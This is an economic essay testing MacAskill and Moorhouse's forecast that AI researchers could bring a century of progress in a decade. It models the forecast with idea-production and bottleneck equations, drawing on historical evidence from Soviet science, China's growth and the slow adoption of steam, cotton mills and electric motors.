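Trends are a poor guide to what an extra researcher achieves, because companies and governments hire researchers where they expect results. The Nazis unintentionally created a better test when they dismissed Jewish scientists from 1933 onwards. The chemists who fled to the United States had lost their posts because of their ancestry, regardless of how promising their research was.

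Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2013), in *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention*, compared patents by American inventors in the fields of émigré chemists with patents in the fields of other German chemists. Patenting rose 31 percent in the émigrés' fields and stayed higher into the 1950s, according to NBER's *German-Jewish Émigrés and Innovation in the United States* (2014). Because émigrés might have chosen fields that were already growing in America, the researchers also used the fields in which the dismissed chemists had worked before 1933, and again found a substantial increase.

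The émigrés were few and achieved this mainly by attracting many new American researchers to their fields. Some of those researchers would otherwise have invented something else, so the gain to the whole country was probably smaller than 31 percent.

This is good evidence that researchers matter, but it also shows how much depends on where they work. The same chemists could do nothing for German industry after 1933 because the government would not let them work. In the United States they found universities that would employ them, students free to follow them and a large chemical industry. The 31 percent is therefore the effect of adding excellent researchers to a country that already had the other things they needed.

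### Soviet science and Soviet products

The Soviet Union had plenty of researchers but almost no private enterprise. In the mid-1980s it had one of the largest scientific workforces in the world, with about 1.5 million "scientific workers" in official statistics, including university teachers. Soviet engineers launched the first satellite in 1957, put the first person into space in 1961, and kept pace with the Americans in nuclear weapons.

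Their record in civilian products was far worse. In *Innovation and Dynamism*, the Hungarian economist János Kornai (2010) attributes every revolutionary new product for civilian use to the capitalist countries, and credits the socialist ones with military products at most. For example, Nikolai Basov and Alexander Prokhorov in Moscow shared the 1964 Nobel Prize in physics with the American Charles Townes for research that led to the laser, but an American company built the first one, and Western companies used it to develop barcode scanners and disc players.

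Kornai's judgement depends on what counts as revolutionary. A list of products that sold around the world favours countries whose companies could sell abroad, and it leaves out Soviet achievements such as the first nuclear power station to supply a public grid, in 1954. But the imbalance is too great to dismiss. Suppose a quarter of the world's researchers worked in socialist countries and were as likely as other researchers to produce a major civilian product. The chance that none of the products on a list of 20 came from a socialist country would be 0.75^20, or about 0.3 percent.

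In *The Innovation Decision in Soviet Industry* (1976), the American economist Joseph Berliner attributed the weakness to a system that rewarded factory managers for meeting output targets. Suppose a manager earns a bonus each month that he meets his target. Installing a better machine stops production for two months, so he loses two bonuses. Afterwards the factory makes 20 percent more, but the planners raise the target by 20 percent, so his bonus is no larger than before and he never makes up the loss. A manager who kept the old machine was safe, because no competitor could take his customers. Capitalist firms did face that threat, which Berliner called the "invisible foot" that worked alongside Adam Smith's invisible hand.

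The contrast with Soviet weapons supports Berliner's explanation, because the same universities trained civilian and military engineers. Military inspectors worked inside the arms factories and could refuse poor goods, and several design bureaus competed to build each new aircraft. Civilian customers usually had to accept whatever the factory made. The comparison is imperfect because the armed forces also got the best engineers and materials. Still, it suggests that letting customers refuse poor goods made Soviet researchers more useful.

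Political control could also send researchers in the wrong direction. In 1948 the Soviet government backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics. Soviet biologists lost more than a decade of work in the field, and hiring more of Lysenko's followers would not have produced better wheat.

### Why Soviet growth slowed

Easterly and Fischer (1995), in *The Soviet Economic Decline*, found that Soviet growth between 1960 and 1989 was the worst in the world after accounting for investment in machines and education, and that it got worse over time. But they could explain the slowdown since 1950 without any fall in productivity growth, because each additional machine added less to output than the last. The slowdown is therefore not necessarily further evidence that Soviet institutions stifled invention.

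The explanation turns on how easily machines can replace workers, which economists call the elasticity of substitution, σ. With K machines and L workers, one common formula is

output = A × (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

When σ is 1, this becomes A × √(K × L). In 1970 the economist Martin Weitzman estimated a σ of about 0.4 for Soviet industry. In the table, A is 1 and there is one worker throughout.

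| Machines | Output if σ is 1 | Output if σ is 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.30 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.47 |
| 8 | 2.83 | 1.54 |

With a σ of 1, every doubling of machines raises output by 41 percent. With a σ of 0.4, the first doubling adds 30 percent and the third only 5 percent, because labour has become a bottleneck. Machines replaced workers more easily in Japan and South Korea than in the Soviet Union, which could explain why those two countries grew fast while relying on new machinery as heavily as the Soviet Union did.

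The statistics behind this account are fragile. In *The Soviet Economic Decline Revisited* (2008), Beare found an error in Easterly and Fischer's calculations that changed the results substantially. Easterly and Fischer accepted the criticism in *Reply to Brendan Beare* (2008), but reported that a modified model still gave a low elasticity. Other economists think productivity growth did fall. In *Low elasticity of substitution or extensive growth?* (2017), Saul lists Berliner and Gur Ofer among them, and gives rigid planning and "soft budget constraints" as possible causes. A factory has a soft budget constraint when its managers expect the state to cover any losses.

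The two accounts may overlap more than they seem to. Someone has to design the machines that replace workers, and if Soviet factories had no reason to order such designs, σ would be low. Poor returns on investment would then result partly from weak innovation. But nobody has shown this, so the slowdown is weaker evidence for the institutional view than the lack of civilian products is.

Easterly and Fischer found some evidence that defence spending slowed Soviet growth, but only modestly, although defenders of the Soviet system often blame the arms race. According to the blog Nintil, they also argued that civilian R&D rose considerably between 1959 and 1984, so military spending had not deprived it of funds.

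Isolation from world markets is a better excuse. Western governments restricted exports of advanced technology, and Soviet factories seldom had to compete with foreign ones. An inventor with a smaller market also has fewer users to repay the cost of an idea. But the Soviet government chose much of this isolation, so it was partly a feature of the institutions in question. Government ministries controlled all foreign trade, and a factory could not simply buy a West German machine or sell its own products in Italy.

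### China after 1978

China's reforms are striking evidence that institutions can change growth quickly. From 1978 the government let farmers sell what they grew above a quota, and it later opened coastal zones such as Shenzhen to foreign companies. *Modern growth surges*, by the historian Adam Tooze, quotes the economist Branko Milanović's estimate that income per person grew 8.1 percent a year from 1978 to 2022, which amounts to a roughly 31-fold increase. The comparable US rate was only 1.3 percent a year during the country's industrial rise, between 1865 and 1914.

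Most of this growth came from using methods that people elsewhere had already invented. A simple formula shows why that can be so fast:

growth rate = growth of the leading countries + c × ln(their income ÷ own income)

Here c measures how quickly a country adopts foreign methods. Suppose the leaders grow 2 percent a year and c is 2 percent.

| Leaders' income compared with the country's own | Growth, percent a year |
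|---|---|
| 20 times | 8.0 |
| 4 times | 4.8 |
| Equal | 2.0 |

Better institutions raise c. In 1970 China was just as far behind and had just as many foreign methods to copy, but its laws gave farmers and factory managers little reason to copy them. Raising c from zero to 2 percent adds 6 percentage points of growth in a country with a twentieth of the leaders' income, but nothing in a country that has caught up, however good its laws are, because the ratio of the leaders' income to its own is then 1, and the logarithm of 1 is zero.

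China's growth is therefore strong evidence that institutions affect how quickly people adopt existing technology, but weak evidence about what produces new technology. Because the growth began without a large increase in research, it is also weak evidence about what more researchers can do at the frontier. Chinese research productivity fell steeply, as one would expect when companies ran out of foreign methods to copy and had to find their own. Chinese companies have only recently taken the lead in industries such as batteries and solar panels, where they now have to invent new technology themselves.

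## The calculation behind a century of progress in a decade

Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse estimated how fast AI research effort would grow, then used an equation much like Jones's to estimate what the extra researchers could achieve. Their Forethought paper concedes that institutional and cultural factors "matter too", but holds them constant for the decade. The same equation can also model what happens if institutions hold research back.

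### How fast AI research effort would grow

The decade begins at parity, when AI systems together contribute as much to research as all human researchers do. MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in March 2025 that parity seemed likely within twenty years and could come well within ten.

The estimate of 25-fold yearly growth in AI research effort combines two trends. The cost of running a model of a given ability was falling tenfold a year. GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes) in late 2022, and less than three years later a better model cost about $0.04. The amount of hardware for running models was growing 2.5-fold a year. A company that used both gains to run more copies could have 25 times as many after a year.

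MacAskill and Moorhouse do not assume that these trends will last, so they set out two cases for the ten years after parity.

| Growth per year | Conservative case | Aggressive case |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for training models | none | 2-fold |
| Efficiency of the software | 2.5-fold | 5-fold |
| Computing power for running models | 2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| AI research effort | 5-fold | 25-fold |
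| Total rise over ten years | 10 million-fold | 100 trillion-fold |

In the conservative case, a shortage of electricity has already stopped training runs from getting larger. (One later passage gives the conservative rise as ten billion-fold, but the calculation uses ten million.)

The aggressive case needs a feedback loop in which AI systems doing research improve AI software and so get better at improving it. The loop sustains itself only if each doubling of research effort at least doubles the software's performance, which MacAskill and Moorhouse think is about as likely as not. Chan et al. (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, think the loop could radically speed up AI progress, but they list several things that might slow it, including a shortage of computing power for experiments and training runs that take a long time however clever the researchers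 are. The conservative case doesn't need this loop, so it is the better test of the forecast.

### From research effort to years of progress

The idea production function is

g = θ × R^λ × A^(−β)

Here g is the growth rate of ideas, R is research effort and A is the stock of ideas. As in Jones's version, λ allows for duplicated work. Doubling R doubles g if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41 percent if λ is one half. The exponent β, which is Jones's 1 − φ, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. θ covers everything else that affects research, including institutions and culture, and we can choose units so that it equals 1 today.

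MacAskill and Moorhouse follow Bloom and his co-authors in setting λ at ¾ and β at 2.4. If research effort grows at the usual human rate of 4 percent a year, ideas eventually grow at a steady 0.75 × 4 / 2.4, or 1.25 percent a year. A century of progress means the growth in ideas that this rate would produce in a hundred years.

The equation is easier to solve for A^β than for A. When A grows at the rate g, A^β grows at β times that rate, so each year it increases by

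β × g × A^β = β × θ × R^λ

The stock of ideas has dropped out of the right-hand side. A^β is therefore a running total of all past research, adjusted for duplication. If R has long been growing at a rate n, with θ equal to 1, the total so far is βR^λ/(λn). Now let R grow at a faster rate, N, for ten years. That decade of research adds βθR^λ(e^(10λN) − 1)/(λN), which multiplies the running total by

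1 + θ(n/N)(e^(10λN) − 1)

At the ordinary pace, Y years would multiply it by e^(λnY). Setting the two equal and solving for Y gives

years of progress = ln[1 + θ(n/N)(e^(10λN) − 1)] / (λn)

β has dropped out as well. Ideas get harder to find during the AI decade, but they would also have done so during the ordinary century with which we are comparing it.

For a ten-million-fold rise in ten years, N is 1.61, because e^16.1 is about 10 million. With n at 0.04 and λ at 1, n/N is about 0.025, and the expression in square brackets is about 248,000. Its natural logarithm is 12.4, and dividing that by 0.04 gives 310 years of progress. The answer falls to about 280 years with λ at ¾ and about 220 with λ at ½.

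MacAskill and Moorhouse solved the equation numerically with λ at ¾ and got slightly more than 300 years. The difference from 280 is too small to matter here. Most of the progress comes late in the decade:

| Years after parity | Years of progress so far (λ = ¾) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 22 |
| 5 | 81 |
| 10 | 280 |

By the end, each calendar year brings about 40 ordinary years of progress (N/n). The exponent λ affects how long research takes to reach that pace, but not the pace itself.

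Their other headline figure, a 600-fold rise in research effort for a century of progress in a decade, is too low. They derive it in a footnote by supposing that effort first jumps 21.5-fold (10^(1/0.75)), which immediately makes progress ten times as fast, and then grows 40 percent a year, ten times the usual 4 percent, to keep progress at that speed. Multiplying 21.5 by 1.4^10 gives about 620. But ten years of growth at 40 percent multiplies effort only 29-fold, whereas a hundred years at 4 percent multiplies it 51-fold. A full century of progress therefore needs a rise of about 1,100-fold, even with the initial jump. If effort instead grows smoothly from parity, the formula above gives a required rise of about 2,700-fold, or 27,000-fold if λ is one half.

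These corrections hardly weaken the forecast, because ten million is still hundreds or thousands of times what is needed. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion without the algebra. It accepts that research gets harder as a field matures, but calls it a strong assumption that hundreds of thousands or millions of AI researchers would make a negligible difference. An error in the growth rate of AI is therefore unlikely to overturn the result, though an error in the form of the equation could.

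### Experiments and equipment

The R in this equation consists entirely of thinking, but research also needs laboratories, people or robots to work in them, and time for experiments to finish. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this in a footnote by splitting research effort into thinking, C, and physical labour and equipment, P:

R = C^0.7 × P^0.3

They take 0.7 from the share of American R&D spending that goes to labour. If P stays fixed for ten years while C rises ten-million-fold, the conservative case still yields about 170 years of progress. For a century of progress, C would need to rise roughly 80,000-fold, which is more than the 10,000-fold rise they allow for in the main text but far less than ten-million-fold.

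The weakness of this formula is that it assumes more thinking can always make up for missing equipment. Each tenfold rise in C makes research effort five times as large, even if the laboratory still has only one microscope. This may be roughly right for the first tenfold rise, since most laboratories could plan their experiments better, but it is very hard to believe for the seventh.

Another footnote, based on a suggestion by Phil Trammell, drops that assumption. Researchers divide up the work that can be done in parallel, until what remains is mostly experiments that must be done in sequence. The growth rate then rises only with the logarithm of research effort. A ten-million-fold rise in effort makes progress 13 times as fast by the end of the decade, and MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that the case for a tenfold speed-up "no longer seems clear". Progress would average only about seven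 times as fast over the decade, giving about 70 years of progress before accounting for ideas getting harder to find. The aggressive case would still bring about 130 years of progress.

MacAskill and Moorhouse nevertheless think a century in a decade is more likely than not. They argue that overall progress is an average across fields, so mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation could speed up enough to make up for slow ones. If the slow fields stay at today's pace and the fast ones reach 40 times that pace, the fast fields need to account for about 23 percent of progress for the average to be tenfold. That seems achievable if we count discoveries, but the argument is less convincing if we count productivity because, as MacAskill and Moorhouse note, industries that improve very fast can shrink as a share of the economy.

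They also expect AI to learn much more from each experiment. If laboratory time were scarce, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of thought to deciding what to test. AI could reanalyse old data and replace some experiments with simulations. People who now work at desks could run experiments under AI direction until robots took over. This is their best reply, because it explains how P might grow and C might partly replace it. But a trial of whether a drug helps patients live five years longer takes at least five years, however well AI designs it.

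They add that AI researchers could train for the equivalent of a million years on one branch of mathematics, or know many sciences at once. These abilities would improve the researchers' thinking but would not relieve a shortage of laboratories.

Finally, MacAskill and Moorhouse say that a fixed lag between research and technology would only postpone the fast decade. This is correct if the delay stays the same length. If a regulator takes two years over every drug, drugs arrive at the same rate, two years later. But if the regulator can approve only fifty drugs a year, a thousand new candidates would lengthen the queue without increasing the number approved each year.

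### Institutions as a multiplier

The simplest way to include institutions is through θ. Suppose that bad laws, secrecy or poor organisation make every researcher, human or AI, only a tenth as effective from parity onwards. The formula gives these results for the conservative case:

| Years of progress in the decade | λ = 1 | λ = ¾ | λ = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ unchanged | 310 | 280 | 220 |
| θ cut tenfold | 250 | 200 | 110 |
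| θ cut a hundredfold | 200 | 130 | 30 |

Even a tenfold cut leaves more than a century of progress in the decade. A single cut delays progress by a fixed number of years, while research effort keeps multiplying. If λ is 1, growth in AI research effort makes up for a tenfold cut in less than a year and a half. Institutions matter more if λ is low, because each extra researcher then adds less.

With only human researchers, and research effort growing at its usual 4 percent a year, the same tenfold cut in θ would leave the next decade with only 1.2 years of progress (with λ at 1). Institutions could therefore have mattered enormously in eighteenth-century Britain and still matter little in a decade when research effort rises ten-million-fold.

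The population account of the Industrial Revolution treats institutions as a multiplier. Kremer lets places differ in how productive each inventor is, but expects the differences to average out over very long periods. In the combinatorial model of Koppl and his co-authors, a ruler who seizes inventions lowers the chance of success, P, which only delays the takeoff. Jones's π favours the forecast even more. It raises invention by drawing more people into the search for ideas, and AI would supply searchers directly. On all these views, holding institutions fixed does little harm to MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast.

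### Institutions as a bottleneck

The result changes completely if research effort cannot replace what institutions do. Let I be institutional capacity, meaning how much research the relevant institutions can fund, check, approve and put to use in a year. One simple way to combine it with research effort is the harmonic mean:

effective research = 2 / (1/R + 1/I)

Suppose R and I both equal 1 today. If R rises to 10 and I stays at 1, effective research rises to 1.82. If R rises to ten million, effective research is still just under 2, the limit while I stays at 1. With λ at 1, the conservative case then gives about 14 years of progress in the decade instead of 310.

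A bottleneck also weakens an argument for a large speed-up. Chan et al. point out that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if today's human researchers were a tenth as numerous or as fast, and suggest that adding researchers could speed it up by a similar amount. But in the harmonic mean, cutting R tenfold reduces effective research by 82 percent, while raising R tenfold increases it by only 82 percent. Similarly, an institute with one particle accelerator would do far less research if it lost most of its staff, but having ten times the staff would help much less because they would all have to share the accelerator.

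The harmonic mean is one case of a more general formula that economists use for bottlenecks. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, ask what happens if machines become infinitely good at some tasks while the other tasks stay as they are. Output then rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

where s is the share of costs that the automated tasks account for. The elasticity of substitution, σ, now applies to tasks instead of machines and workers. The harmonic mean has a σ of 0.5. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 for the American economy, and their model automates research as well as production. Applied to research alone, the formula gives:

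| Share of research costs that AI takes over | Rise in research if σ is 0.5 | Rise in research if σ is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 2-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 90 percent | 10-fold | 2.7-fold |
| 99 percent | 100-fold | 7.2-fold |

If σ is 0.3 and the 1 percent of work that AI cannot do stays as it is, even an unlimited supply of thinking at no cost would not make research ten times as fast. Jones (2026) similarly concludes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that AI must take over the vast majority of these weak links before growth speeds up much. He points out that computers already invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert.

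People can relieve some bottlenecks by changing jobs, as *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) takes into account. If L is the number of human researchers and α is the share of research tasks that AI can do, then

most research possible = L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

When AI takes over half the tasks and σ is 0.5, research can reach at most four times its original level, rather than twice, because everyone moves to the other half. When AI takes over 90 percent, the limit is a hundred times. Institutions could gain in the same way if officials who spend most of their week reading files handed the reading to AI and decided many more cases. But moving staff will not shorten a legal waiting period. The US drug regulator, for example, must announce an advisory meeting at least 15 days in advance.

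Several historians and economists describe institutions as something like a bottleneck. North and Weingast call secure contracts a necessary condition for a modern economy. McCloskey (2021), in *Institutions Matter, But Not as Much as Neo-institutionalists Believe*, compares reasonably good institutions to the oxygen people need to live. That comparison implies a threshold, beyond which better institutions add nothing, and rich countries already have institutions good enough for today's research. Her view would limit the forecast only if research at ten times the pace needed more from institutions.

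The best evidence for a bottleneck comes from the Soviet Union, which had many scientists but produced few new civilian products. Its scientists still did excellent physics. The bottleneck lay mainly between the laboratory and the factory, and one like it would limit the use of inventions more than their number. MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast is about inventions, so the Soviet case weakens it less than it would weaken a forecast of living standards.

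### Institutions as a product of growth

A bottleneck matters less if it widens as research speeds up. Suppose effective research is still the harmonic mean, with λ at 1, but institutional capacity now grows too. In the conservative case, the results are:

| Institutional capacity | Years of progress in the decade |
|---|---|
| stays fixed | 14 |
| doubles every ten years | 19 |
| doubles every two years | 52 |
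| doubles every year | 119 |

A century of progress in a decade would require capacity to double about every 14 months. Research effort would be doubling about every five months, so in this version of the calculation the pace of progress depends almost entirely on institutions.

British history supports the idea that institutions respond to growth, since better trade led Parliament to pass more acts rearranging property. But Parliament took generations to go from 25 acts a session to 200, only three doublings, which suggests that institutions adapt slowly.

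MacAskill and Moorhouse expect much stronger pressure to adapt. They argue in Forethought's paper that the rewards would push governments to remove regulatory barriers to power stations and chip factories, and that it would be enough for a few countries to go first. Mokyr makes a similar argument about Europe, where a heretic needed only one tolerant ruler. The argument works well for research that can move abroad and whose results can cross borders. But a cure that one country approves still needs approval in the others, although their regulators would at least have evidence from the first country's patients.

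Elsewhere in the paper, they emphasise how slowly institutions change. They compare a tenfold acceleration to living through the century from 1925 to 2025 while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day, and they expect "rigid schedules" to leave many political institutions behind. They treat this mainly as a danger, because governments would make hasty decisions about new weapons and other inventions, rather than as something that would slow the inventions down. Institutions could fall behind without slowing invention if research needs little from them. A company can design a weapon without waiting for parliament to debate it, but it cannot test a vaccine on thousands of people without hospitals, ethics committees and usually a regulator.

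### Walker's argument from Mokyr

Walker (2026), in *A Second Industrial Enlightenment*, makes the fullest case that AI would need new institutions to speed up science. Walker responds to Amodei's "country of geniuses" and builds on Mokyr's feedback loop between people who know why things work and people who know how to make them. For example, James Watt's correspondence with the chemist Joseph Black helped Watt understand his engine, and Watt's struggle to waste less steam drew Black's attention to latent heat. Walker argues that AI greatly improves the flow of knowledge in one direction, since an engineer can now get the relevant chemistry from a model in seconds, but that nobody has built an equally good channel for sending the engineer's surprising findings back to chemists.

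Walker gives a recent example of the loop working. In 2020 engineers at Toyota's North American research laboratory found that solid-state batteries were failing in a way theory had not predicted. Pores formed at an internal boundary and started cracks. Researchers at Vanderbilt University used the finding to revise the theory, which gave Toyota's engineers better design rules. This work required a deliberate collaboration between a company, a university and a national laboratory, and Walker thinks such arrangements are rare. Companies usually keep their failures secret from competitors, and academics get little credit for investigating someone else's odd result.

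Walker also reinterprets Amodei's main example, the discovery of CRISPR gene editing. It depended on Francisco Mojica's unexpected observation of repeated DNA sequences in microbes that live in salt, and later on Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier seeing that a bacterial defence could edit genes. AI might have found the connection years earlier, as Amodei says, but not before someone had looked at the microbes. Walker argues that once AI has found the connections hidden in published work, further progress depends on new observations.

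According to Walker, AI may be narrowing the range of those observations. A study by Hao, Xu, Li and Evans found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers and received nearly five times as many citations. But the range of topics studied shrank by 4.6 percent, and scientists engaged with one another's work 22 percent less. Walker calls this an exploitation trap, because AI works best on questions with plenty of data and scientists' careers reward quick results. The study is reasonable evidence about people competing for publications, but weaker evidence about millions of AI researchers, because their owners could assign some of them to neglected questions.

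How seriously Walker's argument threatens the forecast depends on where it enters the equation. If a broken feedback loop makes ideas get harder to find more quickly, it raises β. The β in the earlier formula dropped out only because it stayed the same. If it becomes k times as large at parity, the formula with θ at 1 becomes

years of progress = ln[1 + k(n/N)(e^(10λN) − 1)] / (kλn)

With λ at ¾, doubling β cuts the conservative case from 280 years of progress to about 150, and β would have to more than triple to bring the total below 100. Raising β therefore lowers the total more than a tenfold cut in θ does, but the forecast could still hold after a considerable increase. If new observations are instead a bottleneck that no amount of thinking can replace, they would limit research in the same way as fixed institutional capacity. Walker's claim that a lasting tenfold speed-up needs a lasting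 increase in surprising observations is closer to this bottleneck case, which is more damaging to the forecast.

### What AI's results in mathematics changed

About half of the essay argues that AI is unlikely to automate the deepest kinds of science on its current path, but AI progress has already made much of this argument out of date. Walker wrote in or soon after March 2026. By then, a Google DeepMind system had produced 200 candidate solutions to problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, only 6.5 percent of which were meaningfully correct, and Terence Tao had said that purely AI-driven solutions had stalled. Walker also quoted the mathematician Daniel Litt, who wondered whether AI could come up with a new technique. In January, according to The Algorithmic Bridge, Litt had rated AI at about the level of a contest problem.

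In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Erdős had made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed*, the model used number theory that specialists had known for decades but hardly anyone had thought to apply to this problem. Walker had allowed for discoveries of this kind, in which AI combines known ideas from distant fields, but doubted that AI would go further.

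In October, OpenAI released 372 results on a single day, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, no efficient method can do even slightly better than the standard approximations unless P equals NP. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years. She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test", which resembles neither of the codes that experts had been using. This answers Litt's question about new techniques. The release also included a faster way to multiply matrices, based on a completely different approach from earlier methods.

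Walker's institutional argument rests partly on the doubts that these results removed. Walker writes that institutions "would be an afterthought" if full automation of discovery were imminent. Near the end of the essay, however, Walker argues the opposite, that more powerful AI makes the design of institutions more important. The bottleneck formula supports the later position. More thinking helps a great deal while it is scarce, but once it is abundant, the inputs it cannot replace limit the rate of progress.

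Mathematics is also the field in which Walker expected AI to advance fastest, because a computer can easily check a proof and AI can learn from the result. A proof doesn't require a laboratory, patients or new observations of nature. The October results are therefore strong evidence that AI can supply original thinking, but only weak evidence about how fast biology or materials science can advance. They fit MacAskill and Moorhouse's expectation that fields like mathematics would raise the average.

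Even in mathematics, people could not keep up. Aaronson wrote the day after the release that hardly anyone had understood any of the proofs, although several, including the one for Unique Games, came with a certificate from the proof checker Lean. Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper so badly written that she needed an AI model to read it. A Lean certificate establishes that a theorem is true, but it does not give anyone the understanding that, in Mokyr's account, lets one advance lead to the next. This would slow progress if people have to take the next step, but it would matter much less if AI takes it, since an AI model can work from a long and ugly proof.

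The way science gives credit also came under strain. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that three computer scientists rushed to publish their own milestone after hearing rumours of the AI proof. In Mokyr's account, European scholars shared their discoveries because publication brought fame and a secure post. If AI companies can overtake a decade of work in a few weeks, researchers have more reason to keep promising ideas to themselves.

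OpenAI's mathematical advisory panel, which includes Timothy Gowers and Edward Witten, advised AI companies not to pick individual people for early access to results. According to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*, the panel wants companies to publish results in scientific repositories with Lean proofs, disclose how they chose the problems, and pay experts to explain the answers. Here institutions adapted to growth far faster than Parliament once did. But the panel didn't have to build a laboratory, recruit a patient or change a law to recommend new rules for publishing proofs.

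## How long inventions have waited for organisations and laws to change

Factories, hospitals and laws change slowly, and steam engines, spinning machines and electric motors all took decades to deliver most of their benefits. If slow organisations caused those delays, a century of AI inventions could arrive in a decade and then go unused for a generation. But if the delays happened because the early machines were not good enough, more researchers would have shortened the wait.

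### Steam

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. To find out when steam began to matter, Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, estimated how much it added to the growth of output per worker in Britain. For engines that drove machinery, his calculation was

contribution = (engines' share of national income × growth of steam power per worker) + yearly saving from cheaper steam power, as a share of GDP

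Between 1870 and 1910, steam engines earned 2.2 percent of national income and steam power per worker grew 3.9 percent a year. Multiplying the two gives a contribution of 0.09 percentage points a year to growth in output per worker. The yearly cost of one horsepower also fell from £7.9 to £4.0, after adjusting for inflation. On 9.66 million horsepower, that saved £38 million, or 1.84 percent of GDP, which adds about 0.05 points a year over the forty years. Crafts did a similar calculation for railways.

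| Contribution to growth of output per worker, points a year | Engines driving machinery | Railways | All steam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | none | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | none | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

Steam added only 0.02 percentage points a year to the growth of British workers' productivity in the thirty years before 1830, making them 0.6 percent more productive over the whole period. The working paper version of Crafts (2004) puts the delay after Watt's engine at about 80 years. The published version dates steam's peak effect on productivity to about a hundred years after the engine.

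Mills were slow to switch from water to steam mainly because of cost. A horsepower of steam cost a Lancashire mill £20.40 a year in both 1800 and 1830, so a mill beside a good river had little reason to switch. In 1830 Britain still got as much power from water as from steam. Watt's engines ran at low pressure. High pressure would have saved a lot of coal, but it required better boilers and did not pay in textile mills until the Lancashire boiler was invented in the early 1840s. Physicists did not explain why high pressure saved coal until around 1850. By 1870 the yearly cost of a horsepower of steam had fallen to £8.

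More researchers could therefore have shortened this delay, since people lacked a good boiler and a theory of heat, not permission to use steam. Railways support this view. Each line needed its own act of Parliament, yet by 1855, 25 years after the Liverpool and Manchester line opened, the country had invested the equivalent of 30 percent of GDP in railways. But engineers also learned by using engines. They developed high-pressure steam in Cornish tin mines, where coal was expensive enough to make saving it worthwhile. Extra theorists could not have replaced the mine owners who paid for those engines and ran them.

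### Cotton mills in France

Spinning machines, by contrast, saved labour from the start. But they needed factories, and nobody knew how to run one. Women had spun at home, at their own pace, for a merchant who paid by the piece. A mill owner had to arrange machines so that cotton moved smoothly from one to the next, and carry power to every floor without the vibration shaking the walls apart. He needed daylight at the spindles, and had to keep gas lamps from setting fire to the cotton dust. Piece rates no longer worked well because the production line set the pace.

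In *Technology Adoption and Productivity Growth*, Juhász, Squicciarini and Voigtländer (2020) used French government surveys to trace how mill owners learned. The surveys cover 340 mechanised spinning mills in 1806 and 528 around 1840. In 1806 a mill at the 90th percentile produced 8.7 times as much per worker as one at the 10th. By 1840 the ratio was 3.2, because output per worker rose 3.9 percent a year at the bottom of the range and 1 percent at the top. Output per worker in a typical mill grew about 2.3-fold (an average rise of 0.82 in logarithms) after owners had already bought the machines.

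One bad decision could make an otherwise well-run mill inefficient. Suppose a mill's efficiency is the product of how well its owner handles layout, power, lighting and labour. A mill that gets all four 90 percent right runs at 66 percent of its potential. If its layout is only 30 percent right and the other three stay at 90 percent, it runs at 22 percent.

Juhász and her co-authors compared cotton with ironworks and paper mills, which also adopted new machines but had worked in central plants for centuries.

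| | Cotton spinning | Metallurgy | Paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of output per worker, percent a year | 2.4 | 2.35 | 0.7 |
| Plants that survived until about 1840, percent | 5 | 38 | 12 |

In the two older industries, good and bad plants improved together, while in cotton the worst mills closed and better ones opened. Cotton mills less than about three years old were 58 percent more productive in 1806 than older ones, even after allowing for their newer machines. If practice with the machines had mattered most, the older mills would have been more productive. Floor plans of 59 mills also suggest trial and error, since mills founded before 1820 varied in height up to seven storeys and later ones mostly had about three.

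The study cannot show how much growth was lost to the reorganisation. Ironworks improved almost as fast as cotton mills without reorganising, so the evidence that learning to reorganise held mills back is the wide spread in productivity among them, not slow average growth. The floor plans probably come from the larger and better-known mills. But the low survival rate is hard to explain without serious design mistakes, and Juhász and her co-authors checked that wars, trade barriers and regional differences did not account for the pattern.

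Learning to manage workers also took a long time. The historian Michael Huberman estimates that cotton spinners needed two generations to develop efficient methods. Around 1830, British mill owners settled on efficiency wages, paying enough above the going rate that workers feared losing their jobs. Law played a smaller part. Britain banned machinery exports until 1843 and tried to stop skilled workers from emigrating, so French owners had to rediscover much of what British owners already knew.

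Waiting could also be profitable, because an owner who let others make the first mistakes could copy the mills that worked. In 1806, mills near a highly productive one were also more productive. But if every owner had waited, there would have been no mills to copy.

### Electric motors in old factories

In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long iron shafts under the ceiling, and leather belts carried the power down to the machines. The shafts turned all day even if only one machine was in use, and a breakdown could stop the whole building. When electric motors arrived in the 1880s, owners mostly used them to turn the same shafts (Devine, 1983, *From Shafts to Wires*). At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor drove 1,200 looms.

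Electricity used this way could save little money because energy made up only 0.5 to 3 percent of production costs. According to David (1990), electric motors supplied about 5 percent of the power driving factory machinery around 1900, some twenty years after the first power stations, and took roughly two more decades to reach half.

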